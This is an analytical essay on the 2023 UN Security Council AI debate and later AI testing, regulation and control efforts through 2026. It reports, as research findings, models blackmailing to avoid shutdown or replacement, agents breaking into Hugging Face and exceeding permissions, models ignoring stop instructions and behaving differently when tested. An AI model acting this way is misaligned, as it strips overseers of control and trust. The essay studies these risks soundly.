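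The comparison is more useful for explaining how AI could give its developers power. When a company employs a person, the wages go to the worker, who can also resign, join a union and vote. When it uses an AI system instead, the money goes to the developer. If AI came to do a large share of the world's work, a handful of companies would collect income that had once gone to millions of people, and governments that relied on AI would also depend on those companies. Clark did not spell this out in the chamber, but it is the simplest way to connect his comparison to the "immense political leverage" he warned about.

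Clark made the point more bluntly in the preface to *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, his published text of the speech. He noted that many people who work on AI policy and safety treat safety as a higher priority than the concentration of power, but he thought the two were linked. Even if somebody fully solved safety, he wrote, leaving the power over AI in a few hands could make society so unstable that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that this position was somewhat controversial.

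If he was right, testing is at best a partial remedy. A test can help a government find out whether a model is dangerous, but it does nothing to reduce the influence of a company whose model passes, and a model that has proved safe would presumably sell better. Clark argued that governments with their own measurements would not have to rely on the companies' claims, and he hoped for "a balance of power" between AI developers and citizens. Better information would help, but the companies would still hold the computers, data and capital. Competition law, taxes or publicly owned computing might change that. Clark mentioned none of them, although he did want AI development to become "a shared endeavour across all parts of society".

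### "A useful thing" or "the most useful thing"

Clark calls testing "a useful thing that we can do" in the UN Security Council's verbatim record, but "the most useful thing we can work on" in the text on his website. The wording in the record makes testing one good idea among several, while the website version ranks it above everything else that governments were considering, including licences, treaties and the agency that Guterres had just proposed.

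Clark wrote that his published text differed from the speech by about 20 words because he had improvised a little. The published text differs from the UN record far more than that, with small changes of phrasing throughout, so the UN's reporters probably tidied his English. The Associated Press (AP) story in The Independent also quoted him as saying "most useful". He most likely said "the most useful thing", and the stronger version fits his closing attack on policy without measurement.

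Clark's text says that, since so many countries' plans rely on testing, it would make sense for governments to invest in better tests. The record changes the meaning by saying that those plans rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest in the area", which is hard to follow. Anyone who read only the record could easily miss that Clark was asking governments to spend money on better tests.

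### What a test can and cannot show

Suppose a government wants to evaluate whether a model can break into computers. Testers set up practice systems with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a hacker would have, run it many times and count its successes. They may also compare its results with those of human experts. If the model gets in, that shows it has the ability.

If the model fails, the testers learn much less. They may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Somebody else may get better results from it next month with better software or further training. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

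Testers can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, the probability that testers see no success in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yet an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about ten successes. Even when testers see no success in 100 runs, they can conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. This limit assumes that they chose the right task and that the attacker has no better method than theirs.

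These limits are a problem for Clark's argument because the second danger he described, unpredictable behaviour, is harder to test for than misuse. Experts can test for misuse fairly well by listing what criminals might want and checking for it, but with unpredictable behaviour they can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. If developers really are building engines without a science of combustion, tests will catch some faults and miss others. Engineers trust a test of a bridge because they also have a theory of why bridges stand up, and AI developers have no comparable theory.

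Clark also spoke mainly of problems that appear once a system is in use, which suggests testing before release. By 2026, testing at that stage was too late for some problems. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer did so during an evaluation.

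Testing is still useful because finding a dangerous ability can stop a release, and a government that has run the test itself does not need to trust the company. But a pass is weak evidence of safety, and a government that took it as proof would be worse off than one that knew it was uncertain.

### Two routes to regulatory capture

Clark told the Council that if governments did not invest in evaluation, the result would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Officials who cannot test a system have to ask its maker how dangerous it is, what the tests should be and whether it has passed. The companies would then in effect write their own rules, even if everyone involved was honest.

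According to the AP story in The Independent, sceptics had nearly the opposite worry, that regulation could benefit rich companies that had moved first, led by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller ones could not afford to comply. If the required tests cost $5 million for each model, for example, they would add 0.5 per cent to the bill of a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, but 50 per cent to the bill of one that spends $10 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

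Clark's worry about who has the information and the sceptics' worry about who can bear the cost are both reasonable. A government could ease the cost problem by testing only the most capable models, which only rich companies can afford to train, or by paying for the tests itself. It would then need its own laboratories and staff, as Clark recommended. So the sceptics' objection is strong against rules that make each company pay for its own compliance, but much weaker against public testing of a few frontier systems.

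Government testing also has a weakness that Clark did not mention. A government laboratory needs access to the models before release, and often help from the people who built them. If the companies can refuse, the testers have a reason not to annoy them. The British institute soon ran into this problem.

### Bletchley and the testing institutes

Clark himself said that much of what he wanted was already on its way, and named the European Union's planned AI law, China's new rules on generative AI, the American standards institute's voluntary guidelines and Britain's coming summit. Britain had also set up a taskforce on advanced AI that spring, with an initial £100 million. On 12 June, five weeks before the Council met, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Clark's company, Anthropic, would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Clark was therefore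 recommending to the Council's fifteen governments something that Anthropic had already agreed to do with Britain.

On 21 July, three days after Clark spoke, the Biden administration published voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic. The companies agreed to let outsiders test their AI systems before release. The speech was far too recent to have prompted the commitments.

The Bletchley Park summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that its developers had a particular responsibility to test it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. Britain turned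 its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute. The United States announced its own institute within its national standards agency.

The British institute is the best evidence that Clark's idea can work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with hiring top technical staff even though it paid less than the companies. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. It now seems that civil servants can test frontier models competently, which was fair to doubt in 2023.

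But the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and that goodwill seemed to be running out in September 2026, three years after Clark told the Security Council that governments had to be able to test these systems. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic, Clark's own company, had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

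The American institute has fared worse. Just before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which draws on the same AP investigation. Clark had worried about testers who depended on companies, but a testing body that answers to politicians may be no more independent, particularly if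 outsiders cannot read its results.

### The state of standards in 2026

In October 2026, three years after Clark complained about the lack of standards, the AI Security Institute was still offering to help companies work out best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards". It said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. Governments know far more about testing than they did in 2023, but the institute wrote that the rapid progress of AI had outpaced several of the methods for managing its risks.

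American efforts have been piecemeal. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the national standards agency launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only the platform provides. Unseen data matter because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, researchers can hardly judge whether the tests are any good.

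The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But developers run these evaluations themselves, so the law only partly addresses Clark's complaint about who holds the information.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House met the six companies on 3 December and published deadlines. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum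 standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of independent board members should also meet by the end of January to review compliance.

Strangely, the auditors are due a month before the standards. The standards are internal, the companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An outside auditor is still better than none, and may well find problems that a company's own staff have missed or kept quiet about. But if each company writes the standard and hires the auditor, the arrangement comes close to what Clark meant by capture.

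### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants much more than Clark asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. Government agencies or testers they license would have to examine every frontier model, and the government could block a model's release or its training inside a company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

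This fills the largest gap in Clark's speech, because failing the test now has consequences. The embedded evaluators would help fill another. With roughly the same access as employees, they could watch a model during development instead of judging it from a few weeks of questions at the end. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators. That arrangement is voluntary, as was the company's decision not to give the British institute its models.

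David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Sceptics made almost the same objection in 2023. It is weaker than it sounds against Amodei's proposal, because he wrote about frontier models and a law could exempt small ones. Exempting them would carry some risk, since, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks would have a better case if Congress set the threshold too low, or if the large companies helped to set it.

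In September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he argued for his own alternative, which is to leave safety to the developers, and said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Leaving safety to developers spares small companies the cost of compliance but leaves the large ones with all the information, which was Clark's original complaint. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* in the left-leaning New Republic, was also suspicious of the big laboratories, but he wanted the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

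By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals. The Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

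## Zeng Yi's warning about human control and extinction

Zeng Yi spoke after Clark, who had told the Council that AI developers do not understand the systems they build. Zeng said that the systems themselves do not understand anything, but that they might still wipe out humanity. He was the only speaker on 18 July to use the word "extinction".

Zeng directed a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory that models AI on the brain. He also co-directed a China-UK centre for AI ethics and, like Clark, briefed the Council by video, according to the Associated Press story in The Independent. In May 2019 he had led the team that published the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles, an early Chinese statement on developing AI for the good of people and nature. Guterres appointed him to the UN advisory body in October 2023, so he was one of the members who decided against recommending an AI agency.

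Zeng told the Council that he was giving his "personal view". The distinction mattered because he worked for a state academy and parts of his speech sounded like the Chinese government's. Both he and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted a central role for the UN and spoke of a shared future, but Zhang did not mention extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries and quoted Zeng as one of an influential minority of Chinese scholars worried about existential risk. Their collection shows that other Chinese scholars shared his worry, but it cannot show how common the worry is in China, because they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

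### What Zeng told the Council

Zeng began with the uses he wanted for AI. Most work on AI for the UN's development goals went into education and health care, he said, and very little into biodiversity, climate or peace. He suggested using AI to spot disinformation and misunderstandings between countries. Then he gave his warnings, in roughly this order:

1. Present AI, including generative AI, processes information and seems intelligent but has "no real understanding", so nobody should trust it as a responsible agent.
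2. It should not make life-and-death decisions for people, in war or elsewhere. Nor should it automate diplomacy, because in negotiations it might exploit human failings such as deception and distrust.
3. It should never pretend to be human. Zeng disliked chatbots that write "I think" or "I suggest", since there is no "I" in the model.
4. AI could cause human extinction in the near term, because people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses.
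5. It could also do so in the long term, because nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". Finding a solution might take decades.

Zeng's rule about diplomacy allows some uses of AI. Ghana's representative praised AI that had gauged how Libyans reacted to policies during peace efforts, and Zeng could have agreed with him because people were still doing the negotiating.

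The rule about posing as human was the one other speakers noticed, and Switzerland's representative quoted it with approval. She had opened her speech by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot at a UN summit in Geneva, which had told a journalist, "I believe it is only a matter of time" before there were thousands of robots like it. Zeng objected to sentences like this. Still, a chatbot that writes "I suggest" on a page marked as AI probably deceives very few people. A cloned voice on the telephone is a much clearer case of AI posing as human.

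### Exploiting people without understanding them

Zeng's first warning, that AI understands nothing, is consistent with his fourth, that it could end the human species, because a system can exploit a weakness without understanding it. A virus gets past the immune system with no understanding of the body. A program that ranks posts by how often people click on them can come to favor posts that make people angry, because anger keeps them reading, even though nobody has programmed it with a definition of anger.

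Zeng seems to have thought that AI's lack of understanding made the danger worse. In his own text of the speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he wrote that AIs "do not have an understanding of human life or death". Presumably a system that does not know what death is will not avoid causing it.

Later tests support Zeng's warning that AI could exploit human weaknesses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by Chinese and foreign experts that Zeng co-led, describes an Anthropic experiment set in fictional companies. Some models from several developers resorted to blackmail, threatening to disclose sensitive information to stop the company from replacing them or shutting them down. Because the scenarios were invented, the experiment shows that models could do this under pressure but doesn't measure how often they would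 do it in an ordinary office.

Zeng's argument that this exploitation could lead to extinction is much weaker. He said near-term AI carries this risk "simply because" people have no protection against it, but the lack of a defence does not prove that an attack would be fatal. He didn't explain how exploiting human weaknesses could kill everyone. His remark about diplomacy came closest, since an AI that fed distrust between nuclear powers might help start a war, but even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

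By 2026 Zeng was wording his warning more carefully. The World Internet Conference report, which he helped to write, says it remains uncertain how likely catastrophic and existential risks are and what conditions would trigger them. It says the evidence for these risks came mainly from tests of what AI can do and from expert judgement, whereas fraud and cyberattacks were already doing a lot of damage.

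### What "no real understanding" means

Zeng's remark about understanding could be a claim about what AI can do. If so, there should be tasks that require understanding and that AI cannot do. Such tasks were easy to find in 2023, because chatbots made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and invented references.

It is much harder now. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP does not equal VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Roughly, the result says that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for a table of numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote about the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both have versions in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so nobody can dismiss them as fluent nonsense. If "understanding" means reasoning correctly about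 something new and difficult, AI has it in mathematics. It is less dependable elsewhere, and the World Internet Conference still found agents too unreliable in complex real-world tasks.

Or Zeng might have been making a claim about the inner nature of AI, which no test score could refute. The philosopher John Searle made the classic argument for this kind of claim in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he speaks the language, but he does not understand a word. Critics reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man does not, and philosophers still disagree.

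Zeng's later work shows that he meant inner nature. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues wrote that understanding comes from thinking, and that a machine can think only if its builders give it a sense of self. They based this on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and added that "you think, therefore you are" does not work.

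That addition damages their case. Descartes's argument lets each thinker be sure of their own existence, but not of whether anyone else has a self, so it cannot show whether an AI has one. The same paper cites research showing that language models can already "comprehend" and induce false beliefs in others. This is consistent only if a system can comprehend a false belief, in the sense of using it skilfully, without really understanding it.

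If the claim is about inner nature, it supports less than Zeng told the Council. He said the lack of understanding was why nobody could trust AI to help people make decisions, but people trust calculators and autopilots, which understand nothing, because they have a good record. His argument is stronger on whether AI can be "responsible". Somebody has to answer for a decision to let a patient die, and it makes little sense to blame or punish a thing that has no self. That is a good reason to leave such decisions to people, even if the AI is more often right, but they can still consider its advice. Later in the speech, Zeng himself recommended using generative AI "to assist us".

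### A reason to protect people

Zeng's long-term warning does not depend on any of this, since a superintelligence might understand people perfectly well and still not care about them. He told the Council that a solution might require people to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He had explained this more fully elsewhere that year, in a passage quoted by Wasil and Durgin. He wrote that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people if they are not kind to other forms of life. He thought humans, not AI, were the main obstacle to the two living together.

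This argument has some merit, because developers train AI on what people write, and people write a lot about how they treat the weak. But the written record is thousands of years long and full of cruelty, so better behaviour now would change only a small part of it. A system can also learn how people behave without copying them. And asking why a superintelligence should be kind assumes that it would care about fairness or the example people set, as people do, which is the point in doubt.

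The phrase "practical reasons" is also odd. A superintelligence that already wants people to survive doesn't need a reason to protect them. If it is indifferent, it would protect them only if they were useful to it, and they would become less useful as it improved. So the main task is to build a system with the right aims, which researchers call alignment, rather than to persuade it afterwards.

By 2025 Zeng had come to a similar view, and he and his colleagues proposed combining two methods. Humans would oversee AI from outside, set firm limits and make the final decisions. Developers would also give AI self-awareness and empathy while it was still weak enough to control, much as parents teach a child, in the hope that it would stay kind as it grew stronger. Members of the group had begun to try the second method on simple agents, including in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*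 (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Zeng and colleagues report that such agents learned to put others' interests first when these conflicted with their own. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about whether the kindness would last in a system cleverer than its makers.

In 2023 Zeng complained that AI says "I" when it has no self, but two years later he wanted to give it one. That plan also carries a risk, because a system with a sense of self may want to preserve itself, and the blackmail experiment suggests how that could go wrong. Zeng and colleagues expect advanced AI to ask for rights, including a right to exist, and they want people to adapt their own values to live alongside it. It is hard to see how people could respect an AI's right to exist and also keep the power to switch it off for good. According to the paper, an AI that is good at inferring what people think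 could use the skill to deceive its overseers, and nothing guarantees harmony.

If a solution takes decades and superintelligence arrives sooner, the warning becomes urgent. The World Internet Conference paper of November 2026 said that humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence would remain controllable, and advised caution in developing superintelligence until researchers had established that it was safe. Zeng had given the Council a similar warning three years earlier.

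### What members said about losing control

Guterres had already told the Council that AI's creators were warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Four of the fifteen members discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI in general, as opposed to AI weapons.

China's Zhang Jun called most directly for human control of AI. He wanted to prevent it "from running away from us like a wild horse" and to make sure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments".

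Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that some models already had abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom and then cannot stop it. He also said that AI models had become "self-programming machines" that continuously improved themselves. That was an exaggeration in 2023. Training adjusted a model automatically, but people still wrote the code, chose the data and decided when to train the next model. The description was much more accurate by late 2026, when companies were using AI to help build its successors.

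Ecuador's representative was the only member to mention alignment. He described it as ensuring that AI's discoveries "serve us rather than destroy us", and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same question. The comparison is only partly right, because those scientists feared what governments would do with the bomb, which has no aims of its own. Alignment researchers also worry that an AI might do harm without being told to.

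Albania's representative pointed out that the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models reach their outputs. He also mentioned warnings of a threat to civilisation from people he called "more alarmist". People can control a machine without understanding how it works, as most drivers do with a car, but it is hard to know when to intervene if nobody can tell that something is going wrong.

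Japan's minister asked whether people had the self-discipline to control AI and answered that they "can and should", but did not discuss what would happen if they couldn't. The other ten members (Brazil, France, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Russia, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States) never raised the loss of control over AI in general. Several of them wanted human control of weapons, and Brazil wanted human oversight to catch bias and errors. Russia's representative assumed that someone would control AI, and said that whether it did good or harm depended on who that was.

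China was the only permanent member to raise the matter. Britain's silence is the most surprising, since Cleverly was about to help host a summit on AI safety and his government's concept note had mentioned the warning that AI might endanger humanity. He told the Council only that AI should be "safe and predictable by design".

### What a pause button would need

Zhang did not explain how his pause button would work. Someone would have to notice the danger in time, and someone with authority would have to decide to act. The system would have to stop on command, and the command would have to reach every copy, which is impossible if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

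None of this is certain. The World Internet Conference report cites tests by Zeng's own Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, in which some models exceeded their permissions or failed to obey human instructions to stop. It also describes the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and three cases at Anthropic in which badly configured test environments let models reach outside systems. The Anthropic cases were partly due to ordinary human error, but that is little reassurance because a pause button has to work even when people make mistakes.

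Governments were also unprepared. Zeng and his co-authors assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. The same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They relied on public documents, so a country with good but secret arrangements would have scored badly.

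### A working group for the Council

Zeng thought it obvious that the Council could not solve these problems in one morning. He suggested that it consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security to deal with both near-term and long-term dangers. He said experts could more easily agree on the science and then help the members make decisions.

This was a modest request and well within the Council's powers. The Council already had working groups on subjects such as peacekeeping and children in armed conflict. But diplomats from the fifteen members sit on these groups and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a conclusion. The same disagreements that divide the Council would probably have divided an AI group set up this way. Zeng seems to have wanted a more scientific group, but he did not say who would choose the experts or whether governments could overrule them.

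No member responded to the suggestion. Zhang came closest when he said that the Council could study in depth the use of AI in conflicts. There is no sign that the Council had formed a working group on AI by December 2026.

The Council went on holding meetings instead. The United States made AI a signature event of its presidency in December 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, was due to chair, according to the UN Security Council's page for the briefing. South Korea presided over a three-hour debate on 24 September 2025, according to the Council's transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Four countries later issued a joint statement on AI in the Council. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, judged in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* that the statement created an opening for future work there "without staking any governance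 claims".

The General Assembly's scientific panel is the most similar body to the working group on peace and security that Zeng proposed, and its brief on the Hugging Face break-in dealt with loss of control. But the panel reports to the Assembly, not the Security Council, and the Assembly has barred it from military questions, which Zeng's group could hardly avoid.

### Britain's call in November 2026

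More than three years after Cleverly's speech, a British prime minister made human control the centre of his policy on AI. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister, that nations had to agree on one core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails he proposed:

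- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail is very similar to Zhang's pause button, but it also includes the useful requirement that people be able to see when to press it.

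Burnham was responding to a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He read parts of it aloud, and Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked him about AI, published the exchange (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this sped up development. They were highly uncertain whether AI could ever build models without people. They believed, though also with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham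 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A government that took the "always" in this principle literally would have to stop companies from building a more powerful system if nobody could show that people would control it. Burnham did not go that far, and none of his guardrails covers what should happen when a developer cannot show that it has control. Zeng did not tell the Council what to do in that case either.

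Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, a forum of large economies, rather than the Security Council. The G20 would give Britain more time, since its presidency in 2027 will last a year and a Council presidency lasts a month. National leaders also attend G20 summits, and all five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, including the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading AI systems. But the G20 cannot make binding decisions as the Council can, and it works by consensus, so Russia or China could block a text there just as easily. Of the four governments that raised the loss of control in July 2023, only China has its own seat in the G20. Albania and Ecuador have none, and Mozambique is represented only through the African Union.

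## Warnings about terrorism, weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation

All fifteen members of the Council mentioned people using AI to do harm, while only four discussed losing control of AI in general. They offered very little evidence. Brazil mentioned a piece of science news, France named three countries, and Russia named Meta, Facebook's owner. The other members mostly spoke of what AI could do, and Guterres said attacks had already begun but did not name one.

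Much evidence has appeared since, a lot of it from Clark's company, Anthropic. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often. The company sees only its own customers, so it would miss anyone who used a rival's model or ran a model on their own computer. It also chose which cases to publish, and said that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to the AP story carried by WDBO.

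### Biological and chemical weapons

Clark warned of biological weapons, and Cleverly warned of weapons of mass destruction in the hands of governments or anyone else. Albania's representative said people might use AI to design advanced biological weapons. All three described possibilities, and none gave an example.

Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, said Brazil had noted "with alarm" news that computers using AI could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and could also design new pathogens.

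He did not name his source, but the chemical part almost certainly came from an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse its technology, which its researchers had never considered. They used their software to search for poisons, and within hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The list included known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even deadlier.

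*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins, gives the time as less than six hours. He also lists a visit to Brazil in 2023 as part of an American government initiative. Brazilian officials may have heard about the experiment directly from him, though his slides do not give the month of the visit.

França Danese overstated the result when he spoke of "developing" compounds. The software produced a list of structures with a predicted toxicity for each, and the company did not make or test any of them. Even King's, where a co-author of the study worked, called the molecules "highly toxic", though a computer model had only predicted that they were. Some might have turned out harmless or impossible to make. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to produce the chemical in quantity without being killed by it, and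 find a way to deliver it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, rightly describes the experiment as showing how easily someone could redirect such software, not that the particular molecules were poisonous.

Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Swiss government laboratory that co-organised the conference, called the experiment's result a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022). But they pointed out that any new chemical used as a weapon would still count as a chemical weapon, and that an attacker would find it easier to use an established agent than to invent one. If they are right, attackers were not held back by a lack of ideas for new agents, and the experiment was less alarming than it sounded in the chamber.

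The experiment also did not involve pathogens, and França Danese gave no source for the part of his remark about them. The software was a specialist tool, not a chatbot, and few people outside the drug industry would know how to use it.

### Whether AI helps beginners

Since 2023 the debate about AI and biological weapons has moved from specialist software to chatbots, because anyone can use a chatbot. If one could talk a beginner through work that normally takes years of training, far more people could make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could give this kind of help, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the models can do it.

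The best direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave about half of them the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus.

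Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a lot of help). People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

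Beginners did much better on tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, novices with chatbots beat experts without them. The chatbots often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best possible results from them.

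Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. They offer this as an explanation for the gap, which could also reflect the novices' lack of practical skill, something a chatbot cannot supply. The models of 2026 are more accurate, so the trial's result may already be out of date. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so they probably lean towards caution. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), many other scientists think the existing safeguards are enough.

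Studies may also need to test people with some university training in biology instead of beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that this group could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 fit that suggestion. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), all five biological cases involved scientists. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological* reported that the scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", whereas Gounder wrote of research that could have supported such weapons. Gounder's more cautious wording is safer, since much of the research that could help someone make a weapon could also help someone make a vaccine. Nobody has shown that a person made a biological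 or chemical weapon with the help of AI.

### Cyberattacks

Guterres made the boldest claim about the present, saying that "AI-enabled cyberattacks are already targeting critical infrastructure" and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He said they were "causing great human suffering". Neither he nor Woodward's concept note cited an attack.

Humanitarian organisations had already suffered cyberattacks. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had stolen data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. It traced the break-in to a software flaw it had not patched, not to AI. In September 2022 Albania broke off relations with Iran over an attack on its government's computers. Albania's representative did not mention that attack in the debate and said only that AI might help people develop new cyberweapons.

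Guterres's claim about "AI-enabled" cyberattacks went beyond the public evidence in 2023, and there was still little evidence seven months after the meeting. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using chatbots for research, translation and help with code. Microsoft said it had not yet found a significant attack that used the models it was watching. Guterres may have known of secret cases, or he may have been using "AI-enabled" loosely, since hackers have automated parts of their work for decades.

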